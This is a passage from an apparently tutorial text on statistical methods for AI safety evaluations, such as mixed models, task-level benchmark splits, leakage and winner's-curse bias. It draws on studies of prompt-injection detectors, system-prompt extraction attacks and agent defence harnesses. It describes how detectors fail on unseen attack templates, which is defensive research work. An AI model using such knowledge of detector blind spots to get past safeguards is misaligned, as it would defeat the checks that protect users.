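With models, tasks, attacks and repeats in the same data, working out each component by hand becomes awkward, especially if some runs failed. A *mixed model* estimates them all at once. It combines fixed effects, such as one for each AI model, with random effects, such as one for each task. For yes/no results, a simple version is

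log(p/(1 − p)) = effect of the AI model + effect of the task + effect of the attack

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, so the effects can add up without pushing p below 0 or above 1. Fitting the model gives an effect for every task and an estimate of how much tasks vary in general.

NIST fitted models of this type, known as generalized linear mixed models, to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about how question difficulty is distributed, though evaluators can partly check these against the data. The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels assigned by the questions' writers.

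Testing extra AI models doesn't add any tasks, but it can give a better estimate of how much the tasks vary, and therefore of how wide the interval around a single model's score should be.

HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. Evaluators begin with a *prior*, a distribution over the values they consider plausible before seeing the data. The software combines the prior with the results to give an updated distribution for each quantity of interest. Its hierarchical models group runs into tasks, tasks into subject areas and so on. Estimates for groups with little data move towards the overall average, an effect called *partial pooling*.

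A simple version of partial pooling gives an errand's raw success rate a weight of K/(K + (1 − ρ)/ρ), where K is the number of runs, and gives the overall rate the rest. Suppose the overall attack success rate is 20%, ρ is 0.3, and an attack succeeds in all four runs of one errand. The raw rate is 100%, but four runs are not much evidence, so its weight is 0.63 and the pooled estimate is about 71%. With 60 successes in 60 runs, the weight would be 0.96 and the estimate 97%.

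Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models, particularly for small or uneven datasets. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning questions. Their model instead gives an overall score midway between the two. Averaging the two scores would give a similar figure, so the model's main benefit is that it also estimates the uncertainty.

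In their GAIA analysis, a standard statistical model fitted the data poorly because so many tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%. A statistical model that gave each combination of AI model and task its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that can concentrate near 0% and 100%, fitted much better. Safety evaluators may need the same change if attacks nearly always work on some tasks and almost never on others.

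Neither method can make up for a lack of tasks. With six tasks, any estimate of how much tasks vary rests on six success rates, and the prior will strongly influence the results of a Bayesian model. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a prior at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can challenge it. Evaluators with few tasks should therefore show how much the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

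### Choices that every row shares

Some choices, such as which language model judges the results, affect all the rows at once, so adding tasks doesn't average them out.

Suppose the true attack success rate is 20% and the choice of judge shifts the measured rate by 3 points. With 100 independent tasks, the sampling margin of error is ±7.8 points, and the 95% interval contains the true rate about 88% of the time. With 10,000 tasks, the margin is ±0.8 points, so the interval almost never contains the true rate.

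Messing demonstrated this effect in a simulation where the prompt wording, the judge and the temperature each shifted the scores. Intervals that ignored these choices contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000. Messing made the three sources of variation similar in size to show the effect clearly, so the simulation doesn't predict how badly a real benchmark will do. The reason for the decline can be seen in a formula for N items, V wordings and R repeats, leaving out temperature and judge:

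variance = σ²item/N + σ²wording/V + σ²item×wording/(NV) + σ²run/(NVR)

With a single wording, V is 1, and the second term keeps its full size however large N becomes.

The effect was smaller on real data and varied between tests. Messing had three language models judge whether 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, were safe. Each model judged every response eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, giving 50,760 judgements in total. Intervals from a single setup contained the average over all setups 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that allowed for the choice of setup. For ratings of political ideology, the figures were 49% and 93%. On MMLU, which has fixed correct answers and needs no judge, the figure was 93% for both kinds of interval.

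In the safety data, disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, the largest share, and the wording of the instructions accounted for about 4%. These shares depend on the scale, and the judges' share rises to 87% on the log-odds scale. They therefore don't transfer directly to a benchmark with a different success rate, but they are useful for deciding what to add. Messing projects that doubling the number of responses would cut the variance of the safe rate by 38.7%, while five more repeats would cut it by less than 0.1%. Using one judge instead of three would more than double the variance.

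Even Messing's wider interval, 94.2% ± 2.8 points, may be too narrow for new prompts, because the analysis treats each of the 141 responses as a separate item even though they came from four AI models answering the same 36 prompts.

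## Training, development and test splits assigned by task

A filter against prompt injection usually works better on the errands its developer studied while building it than on others. To measure how well it works on other errands, the developer has to set some aside until the filter is finished. The running example therefore has 18 errands for training, 6 for development and 6 for testing.

### What each set is for

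The sets differ in the decisions that people may base on them:

- Developers may use the *training set* for anything. They can read its transcripts, write filter rules, invent attacks or fit a classifier to its rows.
- They use the *development set* to choose among finished candidates, for example which of eight filters to keep or how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it.
- They use the *test set* only to measure the final choice, and they report the result whatever it is.

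If a developer adjusts the filter after seeing a poor test result, the six test errands have in effect become part of the development set, and the next test figure has to be measured on new errands.

A detector's threshold needs to be chosen on data separate from the test rows. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors that score each prompt from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an injection. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.002 on the development rows and kept the one with the best F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Five training runs of one detector, identical except for the random seed, led to thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904. With thresholds varying this widely, choosing one on the test rows could have inflated the test score.

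Papers use different names for these splits. Shire and Kim call their development set "validation". In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that remembers past attacks. They filled its memory from what they call a development split, which is a training set in the terms used here. From HarmBench, they used 80 harmful requests to fill the memory and 320 others for testing. From AgentHarm, they used 32 for the memory and 176 for testing, which would be 8 and 44 base tasks if all four versions of each task stayed in the same split.

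In both cases the test set is several times larger than the other set. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) put an even larger share of its tasks in the test set, using 48 tasks from the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark to develop a defence and 240 to test it. Large training sets make sense for fitting a classifier with millions of parameters. A developer who only needs to write a warning or a few filter rules could probably manage with fewer than 18 of the 30 errands, and a larger test set would narrow the margin of error.

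### Assigning tasks with a hash

A good assignment rule leaves nobody a choice about where a particular task goes. One way to get this is with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. For the running example, the steps would be:

1. Choose a *salt*, which is a fixed piece of text such as "email-agent-v1", and publish it before running any model.
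2. Join the salt to the task's identifier, giving "email-agent-v1/errand-17".
3. Put the joined text through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which returns a whole number between 0 and 2²⁵⁶ − 1.
4. Divide that number by 100 and keep the remainder, which is between 0 and 99.
5. Send remainders 0–59 to training, 60–79 to development and 80–99 to test.

If the remainder for errand 17 is 83, the errand goes to the test set. Its 300 rows go with it, because the calculation doesn't use the model, condition, attack or repeat.

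Anyone with the salt and the identifiers can repeat these steps and get the same split. A task also keeps its side when the benchmark grows, since its remainder doesn't depend on any other task. Evaluators can add a sixth model, another attack or 100 new errands without moving an old errand from training to test. (They do need a standard hash function. Python's built-in one, by default, gives different values for the same text each time the program starts.)

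The rule also stops people from redrawing the split after they see the results, but only if they committed to the salt beforehand. Someone who privately tries 20 salts and publishes the one with the best test score has redrawn the split 20 times. The benchmark's name and version make a good salt because they leave little to choose. Task identifiers also need to be fixed in advance, since renaming a task can move it to a different split.

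### Random seeds and index rules

Most evaluators shuffle the task list with a random number generator, divide it into splits of the desired sizes and record the seed, the number that starts the generator. Anyone with the same seed, the same list in the same order and compatible software can reproduce the splits.

If evaluators add one errand to the 30 and shuffle again, the result is practically a new draw, even with the old seed. Each of the six test errands has only a 6 in 31 chance of staying in the test set. On average, about five of them would leave, and errands that developers have already studied would replace most of them.

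It is also easy to try different seeds until one gives a favorable split. Several of the papers discussed here use 42, a conventional choice that gives some reassurance that nobody did this. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) uses a fixed split and also redraws the development and test halves 200 times for each system under study. It computes the seed from the system's identifier, so nobody has to pick one. The spread of the 200 results shows how much they depend on the split.

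Assigning tasks by their position in a sorted list needs no random seed. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) split KramaBench this way in *EMMA*, a paper about agents that learn from past tasks, not about safety. KramaBench has 104 data-analysis tasks in six fields and no official split. They divided each field into easy and hard tasks, sorted each group by identifier and put every fifth task in the training set. The training set has 28 tasks, or 27% of the total instead of 20%, apparently because the count starts with the first task in each of the 12 groups, which rounds each group's share up to a whole task.

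Index rules have two weaknesses. Adding a task near the top of the list shifts every later task by one place, so many can move to a different split. The rule can also coincide with a repeating pattern in the list. If the 30 errands came in blocks of five, one block per mailbox, and each block ended with a payment, a rule that selects every fifth errand could select only payments.

| | Recorded seed | Index rule | Hash with ranges |
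| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed to repeat the split | Seed, ordered task list, compatible software | Task list and sorting rule | Salt and task identifiers |
| Effect of adding a task | Most tasks may change sides | Later tasks may change sides | No task changes sides |
| What someone could redraw | The seed | The sorting rule or starting point | The salt |
| Sizes of the sets | Exact | Nearly exact | Vary by chance |

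Whichever rule they use, evaluators can save the finished list of tasks and publish a checksum, a hash of the whole file. If anyone later moves a row, the checksum no longer matches. Shire and Kim published a SHA-256 checksum for every part of their benchmark. Niu and colleagues built the check into the program that loads their splits, which will not run if the data has changed.

A checksum can prove that a file hasn't changed since someone published the checksum, but not that it hadn't changed before then. Li and colleagues say they built their Agent-SafetyBench split once and never rebuilt it, yet the names of both sets end in "v2". The suffix may have an innocent explanation, such as a corrected identifier. A checksum dated before the first experiment would show whether the split changed after experiments began.

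### When there are only 30 tasks

Hash ranges give the right proportions on average, but with few tasks the actual numbers can be far off. Each errand lands in the test range with probability 0.2, so the number of test errands follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly six is only 18%. The chance of two or fewer is

0.8³⁰ + 30 × 0.2 × 0.8²⁹ + 435 × 0.2² × 0.8²⁸ = 0.001 + 0.009 + 0.034 = 0.044

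or about 4%. There is also a 6% chance of ten or more, which would leave too few errands for the other sets.

Evaluators can avoid this by sorting the errands by their full hash values and assigning the first 18 to training, the next 6 to development and the last 6 to testing. The sizes are then exact, and the split still needs no seed. However, adding a new errand can move an existing one into a different split. To prevent this, evaluators can keep the saved list for the old errands and apply the rule only to the new ones.

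They can also *stratify*, which means splitting each type of task separately. If the 30 errands were 10 payments, 10 calendar jobs and 10 email jobs, sorting each type and cutting it 6/2/2 would put two of each type in the test set. Without stratification, the test set might by chance have no payments.

Stratifying a split by a label such as mailbox spreads each mailbox's errands over the training, development and test sets, while grouping by that label keeps them all in one set. Niu and colleagues stratified a reasoning benchmark with 23 categories, putting 4 questions from each category in the training set and 16 in the evaluation set, so their score measures performance on new questions in familiar categories. To measure performance on unfamiliar categories, they would have had to hold out whole categories.

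### What goes wrong when rows are split at random

If an evaluator shuffles the running example's 9,000 rows and puts 20% of them in the test set, all 30 errands will almost certainly have rows both in the test set and outside it. An errand stays out of the test set only if all 300 of its rows do, and the chance of that is 0.8³⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10²⁹. With only one model's 60 rows per errand, the chance is still about 1 in 650,000.

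A random split of rows leaves each test row with about 180 training rows from the same errand. A filter that has only learned to block the account number in errand 17 will pass errand 17's test rows, so the test doesn't measure how it handles an account number it hasn't seen. This is a form of *leakage*, in which information that wouldn't be available in real use passes from the test data into the training data. A random split is harmless only when the score is meant to cover just these 30 errands.

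In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. They put 9,968 prompts to 16 models, using several attack techniques, and got 563,216 rows, or about 57 per prompt. A question that draws a harmful answer from one model may well do so from another. They therefore had to deal with the risk that a classifier trained on the first answer would recognise the question and call the second answer harmful without judging it.

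Jeon and colleagues put all rows with the same question text on the same side of the split, whatever the model, attack or settings. They did this with the StratifiedGroupKFold function, which divided the questions into five parts with about the same share of harmful answers in each. The classifier trains on four parts and is checked on the fifth, and this repeats until each part has been held out once. The prompts come from 14 collections, some of which overlap. Grouping by exact text would treat two wordings of the same request as separate questions, so they could end up on different sides.

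They also built a separate test set of 1,400 items from two other benchmarks. Running each item with four models, four attack techniques and two temperatures expanded the set to 42,899 rows. Its labels come from the original benchmarks and describe the prompt, not the answer, so all of a prompt's rows, up to 32, share one label. The 42,899 rows therefore contain only 1,400 separate labels.

### Keeping families together

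If tasks come in families, splitting by task can still put closely related tasks in both the training and test sets. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) compares detectors on documents with hidden instructions. Its attacks come in nearly identical pairs, one with an ordinary injection and the other with an injection that waits for a trigger. Assigning rows separately, with 80% in training, would have put the counterparts of four out of five test attacks in the training set. The study keeps pairs together, so the 4,004 attacks in its test set are 2,002 pairs.

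Families are larger in PIDS-Bench. Shire and Kim had a language model paraphrase harmless prompts over one to three rounds and write three variants of certain attacks. They call a source text and all its descendants a seed family. Before splitting the rows, they assigned each whole family to training, development or test. This gave 27,093 training rows, 3,989 development rows and 3,918 test rows.

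Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, state the same rule as a formula. Their benchmark, SafeWebWorld, tests whether a model that predicts the result of a web agent's next action keeps the information needed to decide if the action is safe. Each example i has a scenario group, written γ(i), and the rule for any two examples is

if γ(i) = γ(j), then split(i) = split(j)

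They assigned the groups before splitting the data into 30,000 training, 1,000 development and 3,000 test examples. They then searched for identical or similar examples that had still ended up in different splits. This check is useful because the formula can only keep examples together if someone has labelled them as a group.

The hash method only needs to hash the family's identifier instead of the task's. But there are fewer families than tasks, which makes the problem of small numbers worse. If the 30 errands shared six mailboxes, hash ranges would leave the test set empty 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Sorting and cutting would give about four mailboxes for training, one for development and one for testing. The five test errands would then all share a mailbox, and the result might depend more on that mailbox than on the filter.

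Evaluators can use all six mailboxes for testing by rotating which one they hold out. They develop the filter on five mailboxes and test it on the sixth, then repeat until each mailbox has been the test mailbox once. Every round has to repeat the whole development process, including the choice of thresholds. That is easy for an automated method, but a person who has already studied all six mailboxes can't develop a filter without knowledge of the test mailbox.

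### How much the level of the split matters

Classifiers can score much lower when whole data collections are held out for testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using data from many public collections. One classifier, which uses the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.997 on test prompts from the same collections as its training data. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when the researchers held out whole collections. This means the chance that a harmless prompt outscores an attack rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

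Ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts, gave a score of 0.996, which hid the problem. The likely reason is that collections differ in style, and a classifier can learn that prompts in one style are usually attacks.

Grouping by seed family doesn't remove similarities of this kind either. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on their test set but blocked about a third of a separate set of harmless prompts from public sources. They chose prompts on security-related topics for that set, so part of the gap comes from the harder material, not the split.

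### New content, new attacks, or both

In a crossed benchmark, a split has to deal with both lists. Suppose evaluators hold out 30% of each list. The pairs fall into four blocks:

- 49% combine a seen item from each list (0.7 × 0.7).
- 21% combine new content with a seen attack.
- 21% combine seen content with a new attack.
- 9% combine new content with a new attack.

In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this design to study attacks that try to make a model reveal confidential text, such as its system prompt. They collected 212 system prompts and 83 attack templates and reserved 30% of each. They trained detectors on 80% of the pairs in which neither item was reserved and used the other 20% as a test set, so that test set contains new pairs but no new system prompts or attacks. The other three blocks are test sets called held-out content, held-out attacks and held-out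 strict.

They compared several detectors, all of which look at how probable the model finds certain words:

- End20 uses the last 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the input.
- Exact adds the opening of the confidential text to the end of the input and measures how readily the model would continue with it.
- Behavior does the same with a general sentence, "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt".

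A small neural network turns the probabilities into a risk score. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 11 models they tested:

| Test set | Samples | End20 | Exact | Behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New pairs of seen items | 3,197 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.983 |
| New content, seen attacks | 6,912 | 0.971 | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Seen content, new attacks | 7,104 | 0.764 | 0.902 | 0.973 |
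| New content and new attacks | 3,072 | 0.753 | 0.894 | 0.966 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, End20's score fell from 0.954 to 0.611 when it was tested on new attacks, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The end of the input often contains the attack's own wording, so End20 had probably learned to recognise the attack templates. New system prompts made almost no difference to its score, so a split by content alone would not have revealed the problem.

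A split by pairs would also have led to a wrong choice, because it ranks End20 above Exact, which is far better on new attacks. For one model, Gemma 4 E4B, End20 scores higher than Behavior on new pairs (0.998 versus 0.978) but lower on new attacks (0.744 versus 0.958). This comparison is cleaner than the one between whole collections because the same trained detectors produced all four rows of the table.

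The strictest test covers less than its sample count suggests. Its 3,072 samples include 1,600 attacks, which appear to combine 64 system prompts with 25 templates, since 64 × 25 is 1,600 and these numbers are about 30% of the 212 system prompts and 83 templates. The evidence about new attacks therefore seems to rest on about 25 templates.

In the running example, splitting by errand gives a test set with new content but the same five attack templates as the training set, so a filter could score well by recognising the templates. To test the filter on new attacks, evaluators would have to keep one template out of training and development. The strictest test, which pairs new errands with the held-out template, would then have 72 rows per model (6 errands × 3 conditions × 1 attack × 4 repeats).

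Testing on a single held-out template gives little evidence about attacks in general, so it helps to rotate which template is held out. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* does this with five attack families. It chooses a confidence score using four families and the development articles, then tests it on the fifth family and the test articles, so both the attack and the content are new. It leaves out combinations with fewer than ten successful attacks on either side of the split. Choi and colleagues ran a similar test by keeping one attack method entirely out of their guard's memory, then letting the guard learn during use.

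### Which items the AgentDojo split held out

Li and colleagues' method uses a language model to write a *harness*, a layer of instructions and code around an agent that checks what the agent reads and does. The method searches through many harnesses and keeps the best one, so the test pairs have to be separate from those used in the search. They split AgentDojo, one of several benchmarks they used, 70/30 with seed 42 and tested on 285 pairs. On those pairs, their harness cut the average attack success rate over three models from 27.4% to zero.

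They don't state whether they split the pairs or the user tasks, and the count alone can't settle it. Version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo has 949 pairs, and 30% of 949 is 285 after rounding. Holding out 30% of the user tasks in each suite, and pairing them with every goal in the suite, gives the same number:

| Suite | User tasks | Held out (30%) | Attacker goals | Held-out pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
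| Workspace | 40 | 12 | 14 | 168 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Travel | 20 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Banking | 16 | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| All | 97 | 29 | 35 | 285 |

Two details point to a split by user task. Li and colleagues describe the test as the "full 285-pair task×injection matrix", and a random selection of pairs wouldn't form a full matrix. Some of their percentages also fit a denominator of 29, the number of held-out user tasks. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, the agent completed 89.7% of user tasks under their harness, and attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against a rival defence. These percentages match 26 and 4 out of 29, but no whole number out of 285. Other entries, such as 73.6%, fit neither denominator, so the figures probably don't all come from the same set of runs.

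The count also makes it unlikely that they held out attacker goals. Holding out 30% of the goals in each suite would give 269 or 290 pairs, depending on whether Slack's 1.5 goals are rounded down or up. Holding out both goals and user tasks would give fewer than 100.

The test therefore most likely has 29 new user tasks and the same 35 attacker goals as the training side. The search ran on a sample of 30 pairs, so it covered at most 30 of those goals, but the split didn't reserve any goals for the test. Both sides also used the same attack template. In the terms used above, this is a test of new content with seen attacks, so the zero is good evidence about new user tasks but weaker evidence about new attacker goals.

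A second experiment partly makes up for this. Li and colleagues ran the finished harness, unchanged, on a newer benchmark called AgentDyn, which has suites for shopping, GitHub and daily life that the search never used. With the harness, the attack success rate fell from 12.8% to zero, and the share of user tasks the agent completed rose from 73.3% to 75.0%, compared with running it without a defence.

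## Selection effects that a held-out split removes, and those it leaves

Suppose a developer tries ten filters on the same development errands and keeps the one that let the fewest attacks through. If they publish that filter's attack success rate on those errands, it will usually be too low as an estimate for new errands. The filter may be better than the others, but it was probably also lucky on the errands used to choose it. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder tended to be the company that had most overestimated the oil. It is a *selection effect*, the bias that arises when someone reports a result because it came out best on the data used to measure it.

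### How far luck flatters the winner

With two equally good candidates, a little algebra gives the size of the bias. Call their measured scores X and Y, each with standard error SE. The higher score is the average of the two plus half the distance between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The average is unbiased, so all of the bias comes from the second term. If the errors are normally distributed and have correlation r, the difference X − Y has a standard deviation of SE × √(2(1 − r)). The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. Halving that gives

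expected excess = 0.56 × SE × √(1 − r)

When a low score wins, as with attack success rates, the bias has the same size and the opposite sign.

For more candidates, a larger number replaces 0.56, but the factor √(1 − r) stays the same. Correlated errors have a part that all the candidates share, such as an unusually easy set of tasks. The shared part moves every score together, so it can't affect who wins. The table gives the winner's expected excess in standard errors:

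| Equally good candidates | Independent errors | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it is proportional to the standard error, which is large when there are few tasks.

Suppose the developer in the running example runs each of the ten filters on the six development errands, with 60 rows per errand and so 360 rows per filter. Suppose also that attacks succeed 20% of the time whichever filter is used, and that ρ is 0.3. The design effect is then 18.7, so the 360 rows give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the standard error is 9.1 points. On average, the best of the ten filters will look better than it is by 1.54 standard errors, or about 14 points, so the developer would report an attack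 success rate of about 6% for a filter that lets through 20%.

A developer who treats the 360 rows as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.1 points and expect an excess of only about 3 points. They might then take a fall from 20% to 6% as proof that the filter works.

The 14-point figure is approximate because the normal curve fits only roughly with six errands. A success rate can't go below zero, so very low scores are rarer than the curve predicts. The ten filters are also tested on the same six errands, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess would be about 10 points, and with 0.8, about 6.

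Running the winner on the six test errands removes this bias. Nobody used those errands to choose the filter, so its expected success rate on them is the true 20%. The estimate is still imprecise, with a standard error of 9.1 points.

### Luck at the top of public leaderboards

In *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks. The benchmarks cover software engineering, customer service by agents, instruction following and the judged quality of answers. They all measure capability or preference, not safety.

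Their method is a bootstrap over tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries on 500 tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random with replacement, keeping every model's result on each one.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks and note the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), because a smaller sample is noisier than the full one.

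Drawing tasks from the full benchmark simulates drawing the benchmark from the unseen supply of tasks. Keeping all results on a task together preserves the correlation between models.

Each draw has fewer than 500 tasks because two equally good models will rarely have exactly the same observed score, and a full-sized bootstrap treats the accidental gap between them as real. Smaller draws are noisier, so the gap matters less. In simulated benchmarks with known true scores, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The full-sized bootstrap reduced this bias to 0.46 points, and the smaller one reduced it to 0.21.

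The table shows the estimated correction to the top score on seven of the 14 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction (points) | Models in leading tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
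| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

These include the smallest and largest of the 14 corrections. The two largest are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The leader's margin also matters. Telecom and Retail both have 114 tasks, but Telecom has a clear leader and needs almost no correction.

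A separate simulation shows that selection bias is mainly a problem when models have similar true scores. Two models had true scores of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winner scored 51.5% on average, but the winners' true scores averaged only 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. When the second model's true score was 60% instead, the bias almost disappeared.

Even a correction of less than one point can matter. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated 0.90 points that luck added to the current leaders' scores.

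To check the corrections against real data, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They picked the winner and calculated its correction on one half, then scored the winner on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the size of the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Both figures are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

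The check also shows that the correction is unreliable on small benchmarks. On LiveBench instruction following, with 25 tasks in each half, the correction reduced the average error only from 7.8 points to 3.2. On Tau2 Airline, also with 25 tasks in each half, it overcorrected and left the winner's score 1.6 points too low.

The same bootstrap measures how secure the ranking is. Two systems tied for first on SWE-bench Verified, but they came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. For each model, the researchers took the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its draws, and put models in the same tier if their ranges overlapped. The leading tier has 13 of the 173 models, or 29 if the ranges cover 99% of the draws.

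Because SWE-bench Verified's tasks share 12 software repositories, the researchers also tried two other ways of resampling. One kept the mix of repositories roughly fixed, and the other shifted all of a repository's tasks up or down together:

| Resampling | Correction for first place | Models in leading tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single tasks | 1.12 points | 13 |
| Tasks within each repository | 1.20 points | 12 |
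| Whole repositories shifted together | 1.16 points | 4 |

(The 1.12 is for first place alone. The 0.90 given earlier averages the corrections for first and second place, because two systems tied.)

The correction hardly changed, which fits Qiu's finding that tasks from the same project are only weakly correlated on this benchmark, but the leading tier shrank from 13 models to 4. This may be partly because the third method has the noise level of all 500 tasks, while the other two rank models on noisier draws of 268. With only 12 repositories, the third method is more a stress test than a precise estimate. On Tau2 Telecom, which has three types of customer issue, shifting whole types together raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points.

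For a benchmark with close competitors, halving the amount that luck adds to the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce that amount to half a point. Most safety benchmarks have far fewer tasks than that, so luck probably adds more to their best scores.

The method needs the task-by-task results of every candidate. If a developer publishes results only for the winning defence, outsiders cannot do the resampling. They can still make a rough correction from the table of expected excesses if the developer reports how many candidates it tried.

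### Choices that safety evaluators make

Safety evaluators often have to pick the strongest attack. Suppose that five templates all have a true success rate of 20% without a defence, and a developer runs each one 4 times on each of the six development errands. Each template then has 24 rows and, at ρ = 0.3, a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-scoring template is expected to score up to 13 points above its true rate, at about 33%.

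This error exaggerates the danger, which can also make a defence look better than it is. If the developer then turns on a defence, runs that template on the test errands and gets 20%, the defence appears to have cut attacks by 13 points, even if it does nothing. The developer can avoid this by also running the template on the test errands without the defence and comparing the two test results.

Choosing the best defence has become a larger problem now that language models can write and test candidates automatically. Li and colleagues ran 15 of their searches for a harness (the protective layer around an agent) on the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark. Each search covered one pairing of a model with a type of work, and a model summarised the failures of earlier candidates to guide the next attempt. On held-out tasks, the average success rate of harmful user requests fell from 50.9% to 12.6%.

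A search like this can also go wrong for a reason other than luck. A harness may block a filename or phrase that recurs in the development tasks, and it then scores well however many times the developer runs those tasks, because the same text is always there. Li and colleagues therefore had a separate model review each candidate harness without seeing the tasks. The model looked for rules that an attacker could evade by renaming a file or rewording an instruction, and sent harnesses with such rules back for revision.

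A flattering development score doesn't always mean that the developer chose badly. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm. In about 60% of them there was no overtuning, which happens when the search for a better development score leads to settings that do worse on new data. A developer can therefore pick a good filter and still publish far too low an attack success rate for it, if the figure comes from the development set.

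Tuning a threshold is a less obvious form of selection. Shire and Kim chose among about 500 candidates when they tuned their detectors in steps of 0.002. Neighbouring thresholds classify nearly every row the same way, so their errors are highly correlated, and picking the best threshold inflates the score much less than picking the best of 500 separate detectors, though it still inflates it. The same applies to choosing the cut-off above which a judge counts an answer as harmful.

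Evaluators can also select a result by choosing what to put in the abstract. Suppose they test two defences on five models, which makes ten comparisons. If neither defence has any effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A paper that leads with the most striking of the ten should say that there were ten. Better still, the evaluators can find the most striking comparison on the development errands and rerun only that one on the test errands.

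### Using one test set many times

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. In practice, researchers use public test sets for years. Statisticians call this reuse *adaptive* because earlier results influence which methods people try next.

Adaptive reuse of a held-out split can inflate a score much more than picking the best from a fixed list. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 that correlated most strongly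 in the training set into one classifier.

The classifier scored over 63% on the test set. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is half a point, so the best of 500 useless classifiers would have scored about 51.5%. Combining 500 lucky attributes raised the score much further because each one added a little information about the test labels.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* to prevent this. Researchers can query the test set only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares a candidate's training score with its test score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. It stops after a set number of these noisy answers. In the experiment with pure noise, this kept the classifier from overfitting to the test set.

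*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard updates a participant's score only when a new submission beats their previous best by a clear margin. One version sets that margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder rule with an attack that submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard greatly overstates how well the combined submission performs, and this bias grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, the bias stayed small. They also applied the rule to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and the rankings hardly changed.

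Both methods need large test sets. For comparison, Blum and Hardt give the standard guarantee for k candidates chosen in advance. The chance that any of their measured scores is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

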